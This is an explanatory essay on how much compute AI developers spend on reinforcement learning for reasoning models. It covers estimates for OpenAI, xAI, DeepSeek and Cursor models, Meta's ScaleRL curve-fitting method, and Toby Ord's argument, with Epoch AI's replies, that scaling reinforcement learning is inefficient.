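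Epoch AI's guess about OpenAI's models was more vulnerable to revised compute estimates. It reasoned that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest runs, because R1 and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra were thought to have used more than 10^23 FLOP in reinforcement learning. R1 is now estimated to have used far less than that, and the estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra would also fall below that level if its chips ran as slowly as R1-Zero's. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had reached impressive scores with under 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, after training on reasoning examples from one of OpenAI's models, so a good score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model received.

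### What developers did next

OpenAI expanded reinforcement learning without a new base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

A month later, xAI reported a much larger share. *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before and a sixfold gain in compute efficiency. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* also gives a factor of ten over Grok 3. xAI didn't specify whether "scale" meant chip time or operations. If it meant chip time, reinforcement learning could still have used far fewer operations than pretraining.

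DeepSeek increased its post-training compute more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of pretraining cost, compared with 5.5% for all of R1's listed stages. If the baseline is V3's 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, or 1.8 times R1's total. Tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied R1's total several hundred times by then. The true figure could be higher, because 10% is a lower bound and may not cover all the training. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models for mathematics, programming and other areas, then trained the final model on their answers.

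In 2026, some developers used more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 1.5 model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, on the same base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining and that results on its internal programming test kept improving. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of total compute to Cursor's additional training. That would be nearly six times the base model's compute, but the additional training includes more than reinforcement learning. Reflection's Beam may also have used more chip-time after pretraining than during it, though perhaps not more FLOP.

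Reinforcement learning's share of compute varies widely among smaller projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours for a reinforcement learning run of 40 steps, about 1.4% of the roughly 53,000 hours listed. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while all the other added training took 327. Including failed attempts raises the 1,697 to 2,472. Neither total includes the original pretraining of the base model. In the Cantonese project, generating answers took more than 80% of the time per step, so reinforcement learning's share of FLOP was probably lower than its share of GPU-hours.

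The forecast of rapid gains was right. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. As of November 2026, Epoch AI still describes this rise as linear. Growth in reinforcement learning compute may still have slowed as predicted, because better methods, data and pretraining can also raise scores.

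### ScaleRL: predicting the second half of a run

A share of the budget shows how much more compute a developer could add, but not what the extra compute would achieve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tests this directly. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, trained language models on mathematics problems and measured the share of answers they got right on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

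gain so far = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model reaches half of its maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was close to 2 for their best method. If B is 2, a run reaches 80% of its maximum gain at 2M and 94% at 4M. Further compute then adds little unless the developer changes the model, the data or the method.

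The researchers compared many training choices at an 8-billion-parameter scale, first in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and then in runs of 16,000. They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. For the longer runs, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the rest. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. A larger mixture-of-experts model followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

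The ceiling varied with the method. Calculating the network's final layer in FP32 raised the fitted maximum from 52% to 61% of answers correct, well beyond the 2-point margin found by repeating runs. Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. Some methods that looked better on small budgets did worse on large ones. The larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

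These forecasts don't depend on an accurate FLOP count. If every compute figure is ten times too high, M is too, and M / C stays the same. GPU-hours therefore work as well as FLOP within one set-up, as long as utilisation stays steady. The curve is less useful for predicting another developer's results, because a new model or method can change all three fitted values. It predicts scores on problems like those used in training, and in some runs with small batches these scores kept rising while results on other tests stagnated.

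### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the gains that take little compute are nearly over. He compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On one, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the model's mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. On the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's graph for o3 shows a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases by a factor of 10,000.

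Ord then argues that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by a larger factor than the last. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining, or about 9%, and yields a better model. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining, a factor of 5.5, and later ones raise it nearly tenfold. Ord thinks xAI reached this point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close in November 2025. He allows that 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning could still bring another one or two jumps in ability.

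Ord also compares this with the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching that step would take about 1,000 times more thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude, it would take 1,000,000 times more training compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a companion essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a possible reason. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long answer may earn only a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP. A constant disadvantage would increase the compute needed for every gain without making the curve shallower, so the difference could explain the whole result only if it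 grows during training, for example because answers get longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that many gains from reinforcement learning come from longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model, but adds that the training also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought. It also finds the evidence for the factor of 10,000 thin, since Ord read the slopes off a few points on graphs whose details OpenAI hasn't published.

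Small errors in reading a slope matter because they change an exponent. A rise from 33% to 66% per factor of 100 implies a factor of about 4,300 for the full climb from 20% to 80%, not 10,000. Better methods could matter far more. According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method used for R1, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. A twofold error in the slope would therefore invalidate Ord's comparison, although an error by a constant factor in the compute figures would not, since both graphs show only ratios.

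Epoch AI also doubts that the extra cost of longer answers will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost, even though each token was more expensive. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold per year. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate this decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.
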